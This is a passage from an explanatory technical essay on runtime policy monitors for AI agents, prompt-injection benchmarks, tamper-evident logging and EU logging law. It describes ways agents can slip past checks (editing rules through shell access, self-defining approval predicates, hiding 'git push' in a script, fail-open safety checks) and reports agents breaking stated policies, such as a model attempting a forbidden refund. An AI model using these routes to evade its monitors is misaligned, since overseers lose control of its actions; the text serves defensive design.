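Other violations continued because Palumbo and colleagues had written no rule against them. For example, the airline's policy allows only one tool call at a time. Without FORGE, agents violated this policy in 34.5% of the turns in which they used tools, and in 34.0% with it. One rule that the researchers did write requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a reservation, but it accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, about any reservation. Once a customer has agreed to one booking, the rule allows every later change without a new confirmation.

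### Approvals in a drug-safety system

MALADE is a research system in which five agents look for links between drugs and health problems, for example whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. The policy requires an agent to obtain approval before it consults drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Palumbo and colleagues ran the system on GPT-4.1, with three questions and five trials each. With FORGE, the number of times the agents consulted the labels without approval fell from 40 to zero. They answered correctly in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE.

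FORGE also blocked 40 requests in its own trials. An approval lasts for only one session, so each new session began with a refusal. The agent then asked for approval and tried again. The experiment shows that agents can follow this procedure, but it is a weak test of access control because the labels are public and the refusal message included an instruction to keep asking until approval was granted.

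### Security against task success

In the customer-service tests, enforcement made agents safer and more successful. Tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, had the opposite result. Its agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages, while attackers hide instructions in tool results. Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in five rounds of 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks.

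All the set-ups below include a defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. One adds a filter that uses a language model to choose which tools to permit, based on the user's request. Two use FORGE, each with a different policy.

| | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
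| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| With tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| With FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| With FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The last two columns differ because AgentDojo counts one of its Slack attacks as successful if the agent attempts it, even if FORGE blocks every harmful call.

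The information-flow policy, which comes from an earlier defence called FIDES, forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. An agent can therefore do very little after reading a customer's email, which explains why it completed only a third of the harmless tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues' *provenance* policy checks where each argument of a call came from. The agent may email an address that the user typed or that appears in a trusted record, even after reading an untrusted document. The user must also have asked for that kind of action, such as a deletion. A request to "delete the largest file" doesn't name the file, so the engine finds the largest file in the listing and checks that the agent has chosen it.

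That rule had a loophole that let the agent delete more than one file. After deleting the largest file and listing the folder again, the agent could delete the next largest. Palumbo and colleagues closed the loophole by refusing a deletion if any listing the agent has seen shows a different file as the largest. However, the stricter rule also prevents an agent that has listed two folders with different largest files from deleting either one.

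Refusals hurt task completion more here than in the airline tasks. The provenance policy blocked at least one action in 151 of the 485 runs without an attack, and the agent finished the task in only 36 of those 151.

Whether the protection is worth this price depends on how common attacks are. Let q be the share of tasks that contain an attack, H the harm from an attack that takes effect, and V the cost of a task that the agent fails to complete. Compared with the repeated request alone, the provenance policy stops 13.9 more attacks in every 100. It loses 21.2 of every 100 harmless tasks and 8.7 of every 100 tasks under attack. It pays for itself if

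q × 0.139 × H > (1 − q) × 0.212 × V + q × 0.087 × V.

If one task in ten contains an attack, a successful attack has to do about 14 times as much harm as a failed task. If one task in a thousand contains an attack, the ratio has to be about 1,500. An agent that can transfer large sums may well meet that condition, but one that books meeting rooms probably doesn't.

The tool filter stops most of the attacks and loses about half as many harmless tasks as the provenance policy. At a rate of one attack per thousand tasks, moving from the filter to the policy makes sense only if an attack does roughly 3,800 times or more as much harm as a failed task. But the filter does not guarantee protection, because a model chooses the permitted tools and an attacker can still misuse any tool that the task needs.

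### One check and the whole task

A single check takes very little time. With 32 airline agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent's side. Whole tasks slowed down much more in some experiments:

| | Mean time without FORGE | Mean time with FORGE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 63.8 s | 63.6 s | none |
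| Airline | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | +5% |
| Drug safety | 59.4 s | 67.3 s | +13% |
| AgentDojo, provenance policy | 5.93 s | 7.70 s | +30% |
| Leak test, three set-ups | 5.3 s | 7.6 to 11.1 s | +43% to +109% |

Most of the extra time comes after a refusal, when the agent has to process the explanation, revise its plan and make another call, waiting for a language model at each step. In AgentDojo, the median run took only about 6% longer, so a minority of runs with refusals must account for much of the 30% rise in the mean. Giving agents the rules in advance should therefore make them faster, because the monitor would have less to refuse.

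### AgentSpec, and what 71% recall means

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a much simpler rule language, which they call the first framework of its kind for AI agents. Each rule names a trigger, the conditions to check and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

One rule requires the user's confirmation before any transfer, unless the money is going to a family member. Rules can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. The conditions are ordinary Python functions, so the rule language can't guarantee that a check will finish.

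In simulated household tasks, rules that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand stopped a robot agent from carrying out any dangerous instructions. Without the rules, it had carried out up to 79% of them in some categories, such as instructions likely to break something. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, such as entering a junction on a red light, hand-written rules also prevented every violation. Those rules came from an earlier project about the same scenarios, so the result shows that the rule language can express them, but not how the car would behave in other scenarios.

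The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run in the test, or 79%. The figure rises to 91%, in line with the claim that the rules caught "over 90%" of unsafe code, only after leaving out 58 programs that, on inspection, did not contain the fault they were supposed to have. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs that could leak information through side effects such as timing.

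Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. In the driving test, its rules prevented law-breaking in 5 of 8 scenarios. For the household robot, they report a *precision* of 95.56%, meaning that nearly all the actions the rules stopped were dangerous, and a *recall* of 70.96%, meaning that the rules stopped 71% of the dangerous actions. (One table in the paper gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases stopped, which would be the recall. If the table is right, the rules missed about 4% of dangers and not 29%.)

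At 71% recall, 290 of every 1,000 dangerous actions go ahead. The engine applies every rule correctly, but its guarantee covers only the dangers that o1 described. If no rule covers pouring water onto a toaster, the monitor will allow it every time, and anyone who finds the gap can keep using it. A learned judge that errs at random might catch the second attempt.

Even the high precision might not hold in real use. If half the test cases were dangerous, the two figures imply that the rules wrongly stopped about 3.3% of safe actions. If only 1% of a real robot's actions were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include 100 dangerous ones, and the rules would stop 71 of them along with about 330 safe ones. Fewer than one in five stops would be justified, and the owner might well switch the monitor off.

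### AGENT-C and the order of calls

Many business rules concern sequence. For example, a shop's agent should identify the customer before it opens an order, and checking only the second call doesn't show whether the first one happened. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built AGENT-C for rules like this. Its language has words such as "before", "after", "for all" and "exists", and its rules can also refer to the shop's records. The rule about opening an order requires that an earlier call identified the customer, that the order exists and that it belongs to that customer.

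AGENT-C keeps a list of all calls so far and their results. It translates the rules and this list into a formula, and an SMT solver checks whether the proposed call would break a rule. This happens while the model is still writing the call. With an open model, AGENT-C can go back a few words and make the model choose a different function or argument. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models AGENT-C asks for a whole new call. It keeps trying until it gets a permitted call or runs out of attempts.

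Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. They report the share of behaviour that conformed to the rules, and "utility", the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

| | Conformance alone | Conformance with AGENT-C | Utility alone | Utility with AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
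| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

A correct implementation should produce the 100%, because AGENT-C blocks whatever the rules forbid. The gain in utility is more informative, although part of it follows from the definition of utility, which counts a task as failed if the agent broke a rule to complete it. In one test, a customer who paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund although its instructions forbade it. With AGENT-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

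The study also directly compares rules with a learned judge, which is rare. Open models conformed 38% of the time on their own, 74% with the judge DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with AGENT-C. On the retail tasks, the open model Qwen3-32B had a utility of 26% on its own, 10% with DynaGuard, 37% with AgentSpec and 53% with AGENT-C. The comparison somewhat favours AGENT-C, since its designers ran the comparison on tasks that depend heavily on the order of calls.

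### Friendly conditions

In all these experiments, the people who built the monitor also chose the tests, and they wrote most of the policies or took them from work on the same scenarios. They knew which tools the agent had and what kinds of mistakes to expect. A company writing rules for its own agent would know less about what could go wrong. Policies written by a model, such as o1's rules, did less well. For FORGE, a model translated five airline policies, and one of them wrongly blocked a customer's cancellation in all five trials of one task. That policy had agreed with a language-model judge on every decision used to develop it.

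The 4,745 attacks on each AgentDojo set-up are also less varied than the total suggests, because they are five repetitions of the same 949 and all use one fixed method. A real attacker could study the refusals and look for a way round them.

FORGE intercepts only tool calls in the agent frameworks it supports and web requests made through two common Python libraries. It does not intercept network connections that a program opens directly, or the agent's final answer. All ten AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against the provenance policy with the repeated request belonged to a task in which the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel. Recommending a hotel involves no tool call, so the monitor had nothing to block.

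Palumbo and colleagues also describe a rule for a coding agent, but don't measure how well it works. The rule blocks the agent from publishing code until a security scan has passed every recent edit. It detects publication by looking for `git push` in the command, so an agent that put those words in a script and ran the script might not be blocked. As printed, the rule also accepts any scan result that contains the letters "PASS", so a failed scan that mentioned a variable called `PASSWORD` could count as a success, unless the scanner's report format prevents this.

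### Checks in agents people already use

Researchers' prototypes are little guide to ordinary software. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex and Gemini CLI, and found 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. They counted 5,017 constraints around these calls, such as a limit on reply length or a list of permitted tools.

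The programs themselves enforced 78% of the constraints. Most of the others were only requests in the prompt. Many of these can't be enforced in code, since no program can check whether a model has "reasoned carefully". But 268 of them were about form, which code can always check. For example, the financial agent TradingAgents prompts its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but never checks the number or the names.

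The 78% covers only the constraints that developers thought of. To find the missing ones, Weng and colleagues had language models read a description of each call's purpose, without seeing the code, and list what the call should guarantee. Human reviewers checked the results. By this standard, the programs fully met only 37% of the constraints they needed. Although 82% of the calls had some check both before and after them, only 5.3% had all the checks they should. Other analysts might list somewhat different constraints. Most of the gaps looked harmless, but Weng and colleagues traced a possible route to real damage through 114 of the 1,697.

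Some of the gaps were in the safety checks themselves. Gemini CLI can optionally use a model to check whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program treats the call as approved. Two later safeguards would block the call if they received an error, but by then the program has already turned the error into an approval. In Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, the policy engine correctly refused a forbidden click, but the code that performs clicks never read the refusal.

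Weng and colleagues reproduced 38 faults in running software and wrote a patch for each. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines, and all 38 stopped the original problem. Some risk remained for 15 faults, in some cases because the decision needed judgement beyond matching a simple pattern.

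## Keeping rules unchanged and decisions checkable after deployment

Weng and colleagues could repair the 38 faults they reproduced because they could change the software. But anyone who can repair a rule can also weaken it, so a shop that uses a refund agent has to decide who may change the rules after deployment.

Supporters of fixed rules argue that nobody should be able to change a machine's most important prohibitions, such as a ban on lethal actions, after deployment. They would put these rules in firmware, where neither training nor prompts can alter them. They accept that any mistake in such a rule would be permanent, because they prefer a machine that errs on the side of safety to one that somebody could make unsafe. Others reply that every large rule set contains mistakes and that the world it describes keeps changing. They think people must be able to correct the rules, and that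 safety depends on controlling how they do it.

### The DAO

In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO tested both views. The fund was a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million, and were to vote on how to spend it. Nobody could edit the program after release, and the fund's terms stated that the code took precedence over any description of it.

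The code for paying out an investor's share had a mistake, here in simplified form:

```
withdraw(X):
    send X its balance
    set X's balance to 0
```

On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can itself be a program, which runs when the money arrives. An attacker wrote one that immediately called `withdraw` again. The first call had not yet reached its second line, so the balance was unchanged and the fund paid again. Swapping the two lines would have prevented this. On 17 June 2016 the attacker used this loop to take about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

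A programmer had publicly described this kind of flaw about a week earlier. The DAO's investors could correct mistakes by voting to move the money to a new program, but the debate before such a vote had to last at least two weeks. The fund's rules also locked up the stolen ether for several weeks. In July, most of the people who ran Ethereum's network adopted new software that moved the money to a program from which investors could withdraw it. A minority refused because they believed the code should stand, and their version of the blockchain continues as Ethereum Classic.

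The DAO weakens the argument that a fixed rule will err on the safe side. A mistaken rule may be safe if it blocks too much, but The DAO's rules paid out too much, and making them permanent only gave the attacker more time. The rules were also fixed at only one level, because the people who controlled the underlying software could still override them. Whoever administers the computer running a rule engine can do the same.

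Fixed rules also prevent anyone from abusing the power to change them. If one administrator had been able to patch The DAO, that person, or anyone who stole their private key, could have taken all $150 million. Many later Ethereum programs let an administrator replace the code, and thieves have targeted those administrators' keys.

Giving someone the power to stop payments but not make them would have avoided most of this dilemma. That person could have used it within minutes of seeing the first repeated withdrawal, and a thief who stole it could have frozen the fund but not emptied it. This suggests that the refund agent's rules should be quick to tighten and slow to loosen.

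### What Prolog protects

Prolog itself provides the weakest protection. It separates *dynamic* predicates, which a running program may change, from *static* ones, which it normally may not. The shop has to declare `known_fraud` dynamic if it wants to add fraud reports while the engine runs. The rules for `allow` come from a file and are static, so SWI-Prolog answers an attempt to add another one with a permission error:

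```
assertz(known_fraud(e))         succeeds
assertz(allow(refund(_)))       permission error
```

This prevents accidents more than attacks. If the rules mention `approved` but no file defines it, a program can define it at runtime and approve its own refund. Loading a second file that defines `allow` replaces the first definition, with only a warning. The built-in `abolish` deletes static predicates as well as dynamic ones, unless the programmer has turned on strict ISO compliance.

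SWI-Prolog also has a setting called `protect_static_code`, which a program can turn on but cannot turn off again. It stops other code from reading the static rules through the built-in `clause`, but it does not stop anyone from replacing them.

All these loopholes require the attacker to run Prolog code inside the engine. An agent that only submits requests such as `refund(a)` can't do that, provided the monitor treats each request as data and never runs it as a query.

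### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

A stronger measure is to run the rule engine under another user account or on another machine, where the agent has no write permission. Many agents can run shell commands, so an agent that shares an account with its rule engine can edit the rules directly.

The component that requests decisions from the engine needs the same protection. In the Open Agent Passport, a system for checking agents' tool calls, that component is a hook in the software that runs the agent. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, acknowledges that an attacker who controls this software can bypass the hook. The agent's tool calls would then go unchecked, even though the rules had not been changed.

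It helps to keep credentials away from the agent, so that bypassing the check gives it no extra access. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that makes decisions on a separate machine and keeps every password and access key off the agent's machine. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, do something similar for agents that manage cloud servers. Only their control software can obtain credentials for making changes, and it requests short-lived ones for each approved action. If the refund agent has no key to the payment system, it can't issue a refund by bypassing the monitor.

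### Signed rule bundles

Somebody still has to deliver new rules to the engine, and an attacker could replace them on the way. Digital signatures let the engine detect this. The shop keeps a private key for signing the rules and gives the engine the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

Open Policy Agent, the rule engine behind Rego, downloads its rules and data in a package called a bundle. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, a signed bundle contains a list of its files with a *hash* of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and with a good hash function nobody can find a second file with the same fingerprint. The engine makes three checks:

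1. The signature on the list matches the public key.
2. The list names exactly the files in the bundle.
3. The hash of each file matches the one in the list.

If any check fails, the engine reports an error and keeps its current rules. If all three succeed, it enforces the new rules immediately, without a restart.

Operators have to turn signature checking on. Unless the engine is configured to expect signatures, it accepts unsigned bundles, so an attacker who can alter a bundle can leave the signature out. The commands developers use to test rules don't check signatures either. The engine also supports MD5, an old hash function for which people can create two different files with the same hash. An insider could have colleagues review one file and then deliver the other, so operators should choose SHA-256.

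A valid signature also doesn't show that the rules are current. The signature can include the time it was made, but Open Policy Agent ignores that field during verification. Suppose the shop has lowered its limit for unapproved refunds from $500 to $300. Somebody who controls the download server but doesn't have the private key could serve last month's bundle with its valid signature and bring the $500 limit back. The shop could put an expiry date in each bundle and add a rule that refuses every refund after that date. It would then have to issue a new bundle before each expiry date, even if the rules hadn't changed.

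### A second person

A signature shows that somebody had the private key, but that person could be a dishonest or careless employee. Banks have long required two people to approve large payments, and a shop can require the same for rule changes. Open Policy Agent accepts only one signature per bundle, so the shop would have to enforce this before signing, for instance with a signing service that uses the key only after two employees have approved the change.

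The approvals should apply to one exact bundle, identified by its hash. Otherwise someone could get approval for a harmless change and edit the file before it is signed. *ZeroGate* (2026) applies the same principle to agents' actions. Each signed pass permits one write of one exact action, so even a smaller write needs a new pass if its fingerprint differs.

When two people review a rule change, it is better for one to read the rule and the other to look at the past refunds whose verdicts it would change, as part of the checking every new version needs anyway. If both read the same misleading summary, they will probably miss the same mistake, so the second reviewer adds little safety. The refund agent may draft a rule change, but it must not have access to an account that can approve one.

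Getting two approvals also takes time, which is a problem when a fraudster finds a gap in the rules at three in the morning. The shop could let any manager on duty tighten the rules alone but require two people to loosen them. It would then need a way to tell whether a change tightens or loosens the rules.

### Changes that can only narrow

Biscuit, the access token that carries Datalog rules, guarantees this by its construction. A token consists of blocks. The issuer signs the first one, which lists what the holder may do. Anyone who holds the token can add further blocks without contacting the issuer, and these can only restrict it. The shop might issue its refund agent a token with this first block:

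```
right("refunds", "pay");
```

A manager who is worried about fraud then adds another:

```
check if amount($a), $a <= 200;
```

The second block requires that the request has an amount and that it is at most $200. A request has to pass every check in every block. If R is the set of requests that the first block allows, and C₁ and C₂ are the sets that satisfy two later checks, the token allows

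R ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂,

which can never contain anything outside R. If a third block allows amounts up to $1,000, the $200 check still applies.

An agent might instead try to add a new right, such as `right("store_credit", "issue")`, in a later block. This fails because the service that receives the token applies its policies only to its own facts and those in the first block.

Changing or removing a block makes the signature invalid. Each block contains a public key, and the matching private key signs the next block. When the manager adds the $200 check, the new token contains only the newest private key. To remove the check and continue from the first block, the agent would need the earlier key, which it never received. The holder can also seal a Biscuit so that nobody can add more blocks.

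The manager still has the original token, so the restriction applies only to those who receive the narrowed copy. If the agent kept a copy of the original, it could still use it. Cancelling a token before it expires requires a separate list of cancelled tokens that every service has to check.

Most rule languages don't work this way, because adding a rule can widen what a policy allows. The shop's rule for large refunds contains the condition `not approved(X,Items)`. A new rule that derives `approved` for every regular customer would let more refunds through without changing any existing rule. A new rule for `linked`, by contrast, can only cause more refusals. The difference depends on how many "not"s stand between the new rule and the permission, as it did with unfinished searches. A shop that wants a fast way to tighten its policy could allow only new `deny` rules by that route, as long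 as the monitor uses deny-overrides and no other rule depends on the absence of a denial. This also works in the shop's first rule set, where `allow` depends on the absence of a denial, because a new denial can only remove a permission.

Making the rules stricter is unsafe for some actions. For example, if a manager blocks all power cuts in a data centre, a fire becomes more likely.

### When the facts change the verdict

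None of these measures stops a verdict from changing when the facts change. Deleting the record `shares_card(b,c)` makes account `a` eligible for a refund without any change to the four refund rules. The people who maintain the card records therefore have some of the rule writers' power, usually with far less supervision.

Some systems store a rule's numeric limits outside the rule. In Uchibeke's example, the Open Agent Passport's refund rule refuses any amount above `limits.max_per_tx`. That value is set in the agent's "passport", a signed file that lists what the agent may do. Raising the limit from 500 to 5,000 there would not change the rule file, its hash or its version number.

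The shop can treat such settings as part of the policy and require the same signatures and approvals for them. It can't do this for every new card record, since thousands may arrive each day. For these records, it needs to know afterwards which facts the engine had when it decided.

### What a decision record needs

Suppose that the customer with account a complains in December about a refusal in June. An auditor should be able to take the record of that decision, run the check again and get the same result. For this the record needs the following:

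| Item | Example for account a | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and time | refund of $120 to a, 9 June, 14:02 | the auditor can't match the record to the complaint |
| Rule-set version | version 17 and its hash | the auditor may test the decision against later rules |
| Input facts | the card and fraud records at that moment | the records have changed since June |
| Verdict | refuse | there is nothing to compare with the new result |
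| Derivation | a shares a card with b, b with c, and c is a known fraud account | nobody can see the reason without running the engine |
| Engine version | the exact release | another release may search differently |
| Limit and cost | 200,000 steps allowed, 12 used | an unfinished check may look like a finished one |

A conceptual design from the software company Oracle records a similar list of items: the policy version, the decision and its reason, the facts about the action, whether anyone had approved it, and a trace. The design does not record the engine's version or limits, and Oracle reports no tests of it.

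The input facts take up the most space, and the amount depends on the verdict. Two shared cards and one fraud report are enough to prove that a is linked to fraud. To check that the honest couple, d and e, are not linked, the auditor needs a complete copy of the card and fraud records at the time, because their refund depends on the absence of any other record. If no copy was stored, the auditor needs a way to reconstruct one, for example from a database that keeps old versions. A shop that stores only the facts in each derivation will be able to justify its refusals but not its payments.

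He and Yu tested replay on a larger scale. Each entry in their log contains the agent's proposed action, its stated justification, the verdict, the action that actually ran, a hash of the facts consulted and a hash of the previous entry. A script went through the log and correctly reconstructed all 7,500 permitted actions. The median decision took 12.4 milliseconds, including 1.2 milliseconds to hash and store the entry.

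The result is less reassuring than it looks. He and Yu define a log entry to include the action itself, so a script could reproduce the action by reading the entry. Recomputing the decision requires the facts, and a hash can only confirm whether a given set of facts is the right one. He and Yu state that their log preserved the necessary context, so the system must have stored it somewhere besides the hash. The entry also has no field for the policy version. That doesn't matter in one experiment with fixed rules, but after a year of changes an auditor would have to guess which version applied. The test covered only permitted actions, so it does not show whether an auditor could replay any of the 2,500 refusals.

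### A chain of three refunds

A record is useless to an auditor if somebody can alter it without leaving a trace. A *hash chain* makes alterations visible by including each entry's predecessor in its hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the standard form as

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and Cᵢ is a fingerprint of the whole log up to that point.

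With a toy hash function, you can follow this by hand. Each entry is a refund's amount followed by 1 if the monitor allowed it or 0 if it refused. The new fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of the entry and 13 times the previous fingerprint. The starting fingerprint is 0.

| Entry | Written as | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $40 to d, allowed | 401 | 0 × 13 + 401 = 401 | 401 |
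| 2. $120 to a, refused | 1200 | 401 × 13 + 1200 = 6413 | 413 |
| 3. $75 to e, allowed | 751 | 413 × 13 + 751 = 6120 | 120 |

Suppose an employee pays the $120 to account a anyway and changes the second entry to "allowed", encoded as 1201. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint gets 414, but the log has 413. If the employee changes that fingerprint to 414, the third should be 133, but the log has 120. Each change moves the mismatch to the next entry, until the employee has recalculated every remaining fingerprint in the log.

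After that the log is consistent again. The employee can also delete the third entry, which leaves a shorter log that is still consistent. No calculation on the log alone reveals either change. To detect them, somebody outside the shop must already have a copy of the final fingerprint, 120. That number is enough, because the rewritten log ends in 133 and the shortened one ends in 413.

The toy function has only a thousand possible results, so an employee could easily alter a record without changing its result. For example, a refused refund of $220 would also give 413. SHA-256, a common choice for real logs, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody has found two inputs that give the same one.

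Signing each entry protects it from people without the key, but the shop has the key and could rewrite its own log and sign it again. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addresses a narrower problem, in which an attacker breaks into a machine that has been logging correctly. After every entry, the machine calculates a new secret key from the current one and erases the old one. An attacker who breaks in on Friday finds Friday's key but can't use it to calculate the earlier keys needed to forge Thursday's entries. This doesn't help a customer who suspects the shop, since the shop chose the first key and can calculate every later key from it.

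Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest, so they rely on auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. Everyone who adds an entry receives the new fingerprint and must pass it on at once, so that the log's keeper can't deny it later. The auditors must also compare fingerprints with each other, because a dishonest shop could otherwise keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the regulator and the other to its customers. Publishing the fingerprint has the same effect, because everyone then sees the same number, but both methods work only if someone checks the fingerprints.

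### Merkle trees

To prove that an old entry belongs to a hash chain, the shop has to supply every later entry, or at least its hash. At 10,000 refunds a day, a year's log has 3.65 million entries. Proving that one of them is present would take about 1.8 million hashes on average, or 58 megabytes. That is easy to handle for an accounting firm auditing the whole log, but not for a customer who wants to confirm one refusal on her phone.

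A *Merkle tree* arranges the hashes in a tree. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it, the bottom row has the hash of each record, the next row has the hash of each pair below, and so on up to a single hash at the top. For eight refunds, the proof that the third is in the log consists of three hashes:

1. Hash the third refund and combine the result with the hash of the fourth.
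2. Combine that with the hash that covers the first and second.
3. Combine that with the hash that covers the fifth to the eighth.

If the result equals the published top hash, the refund is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for one refund in a year of the shop's refunds takes 22 hashes, or about 700 bytes. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach reduced the proof for a random event to about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

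The shop can also use the tree to prove that it has only added entries to the end of its log. Suppose an auditor has the top hash from when the log had three entries and another from when it had seven. The shop sends five hashes, which cover entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The auditor can rebuild the old top hash from the first two and the new one from all five. If both match the ones the auditor already has, the first three entries have not changed, and the auditor has checked this without seeing them.

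Crosby and Wallach add a way to check that search results are complete. Suppose an auditor asks the shop for every refund above $500. Each point in the tree also stores the largest amount below it, and the hashes cover these amounts. The shop can then skip a branch only by showing that the branch's largest amount is $500 or less. This catches omissions, but not an entry whose amount was false when the shop first wrote it.

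On a single processor core in 2009, the software handled 1,750 events per second, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere. At the lower rate, it would process a shop's 10,000 daily refunds in about six seconds.

### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport combines several of these measures in a system that people can already install. When an agent tries to use a tool, a hook sends the request to a policy engine. The engine denies the request if the passport is inactive or doesn't list that kind of action, if no policy exists for it, or if any rule in the policy matches. The rules consist of comparisons and tests for membership in a list, so every check finishes. Each decision gets a digital signature, and a separate SHA-256 hash chain links each agent's decisions.

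Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds per decision over 1,000 requests, and 71 to 77 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, depending on the set-up. Signing took about 10 of the 53 milliseconds. The figure covers time on the vendor's servers but not on the network. Running the check on the user's own machine took longer, at 174 milliseconds, mainly because each check had to start a Python program.

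The 53 milliseconds don't include writing to the log, which takes about 9 more and happens after the engine has returned its decision. If the server fails in between, the agent may carry out an action that the log doesn't contain. That hardly matters for a web search, but a shop handling payments would do better to write the log entry before releasing the money, even though this delays the payment by about 9 milliseconds.

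Because the chains are separate, an operator can delete one agent's entire chain and leave the others consistent, so an outside witness needs a list of the agents as well as the latest fingerprint for each. According to *aiAuthZ*, the system identifies the agent behind each message, not the person. Its log can show that the refund agent asked for a payment, but not whether the prompt came from a customer or someone posing as one.

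Uchibeke also ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy 74.6% of attempts succeeded, and under a strict one none of 879 did, although the vendor had offered a $5,000 prize. In several sessions the attackers convinced the language model, but the engine refused the transfer. However, Uchibeke describes the strict policy as having no permitted capabilities and a limit of $0, so it would have blocked honest transfers too. The contest therefore provides little evidence about policies that have to allow honest payments. Uchibeke founded the company that sells the system, and discloses this.

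### What EU law requires

For some systems in the European Union, logs will soon be a legal duty. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to:

- identify situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it;
- monitor the system after it goes on sale;
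- let the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

The article sets more specific requirements for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require companies to keep the logs for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.

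The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit checks. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed both dates, and that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. A system in use before its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities face separate rules. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a similar agent that decided who may buy on credit might.

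Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or replay, so a company could apparently comply with an ordinary log file that its own staff can edit. But the reference to modifications gives companies a reason to log rule changes as well as decisions. If the shop records each new rule set in the same hash chain as its refunds, an auditor can see which version was in force at any point, and whether someone briefly loosened a limit.

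*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor supervision. For example, when a manager approves a refund above $500, an ordinary log looks the same whether the manager studied the case for ten minutes or approved forty cases in one minute without opening them. Recording how long each case was open would show the difference, but it would also put the manager under surveillance.

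### Complete records and private ones

The record that explains the refusal to account a also contains the card links and fraud status of b and c, neither of whom asked for a refund. If the shop sends the customer the full record, it tells one person that another is on a fraud list. The shop can give the customer a shorter explanation and keep the full record for the auditor, but it still has to store the data.

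EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and in some cases to erase it on request, but a hash chain is designed to make removal visible. The usual compromise is to keep the personal data outside the chain and put only its hash inside. The shop can then delete the data when required and leave the hash, and the chain still passes verification.

The hash has to include a long random number that the shop deletes along with the data. Without it, an employee could recover a deleted entry such as "refund of $120 to account a, refused" by hashing every likely entry until one matched, because there are few possible entries of that form.

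Crosby and Wallach offer a way to check that deletions follow an agreed policy. If each entry stores the date until which the shop must keep it, and each point in the tree stores the latest such date among the entries below it, the shop can delete an expired branch and prove that it no longer had to keep anything in it.

Once the facts are deleted, though, nobody can repeat the decision. The hash shows that the shop had some particular set of facts in June, but not what they were. The shop therefore has to keep the facts long enough to cover most complaints, then delete them. If customers have a year to dispute a refusal, thirteen months is long enough. Keeping the facts for ten years would mostly give thieves more to steal.

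### Perfect records of a wrong rule

The shop's rule for large refunds could still be wrong after two people have approved the rules, the engine has checked the signature, every refund has been recorded in a Merkle tree, and an outside auditor has replayed each one with the same result. The rule could leave out postage, as in the earlier case of the $515 refund that never got the manager's approval it needed. Replaying that refund would repeat the mistake. *ZeroGate* similarly notes that an issuer's signature "does not prove that its decision procedure was sound".

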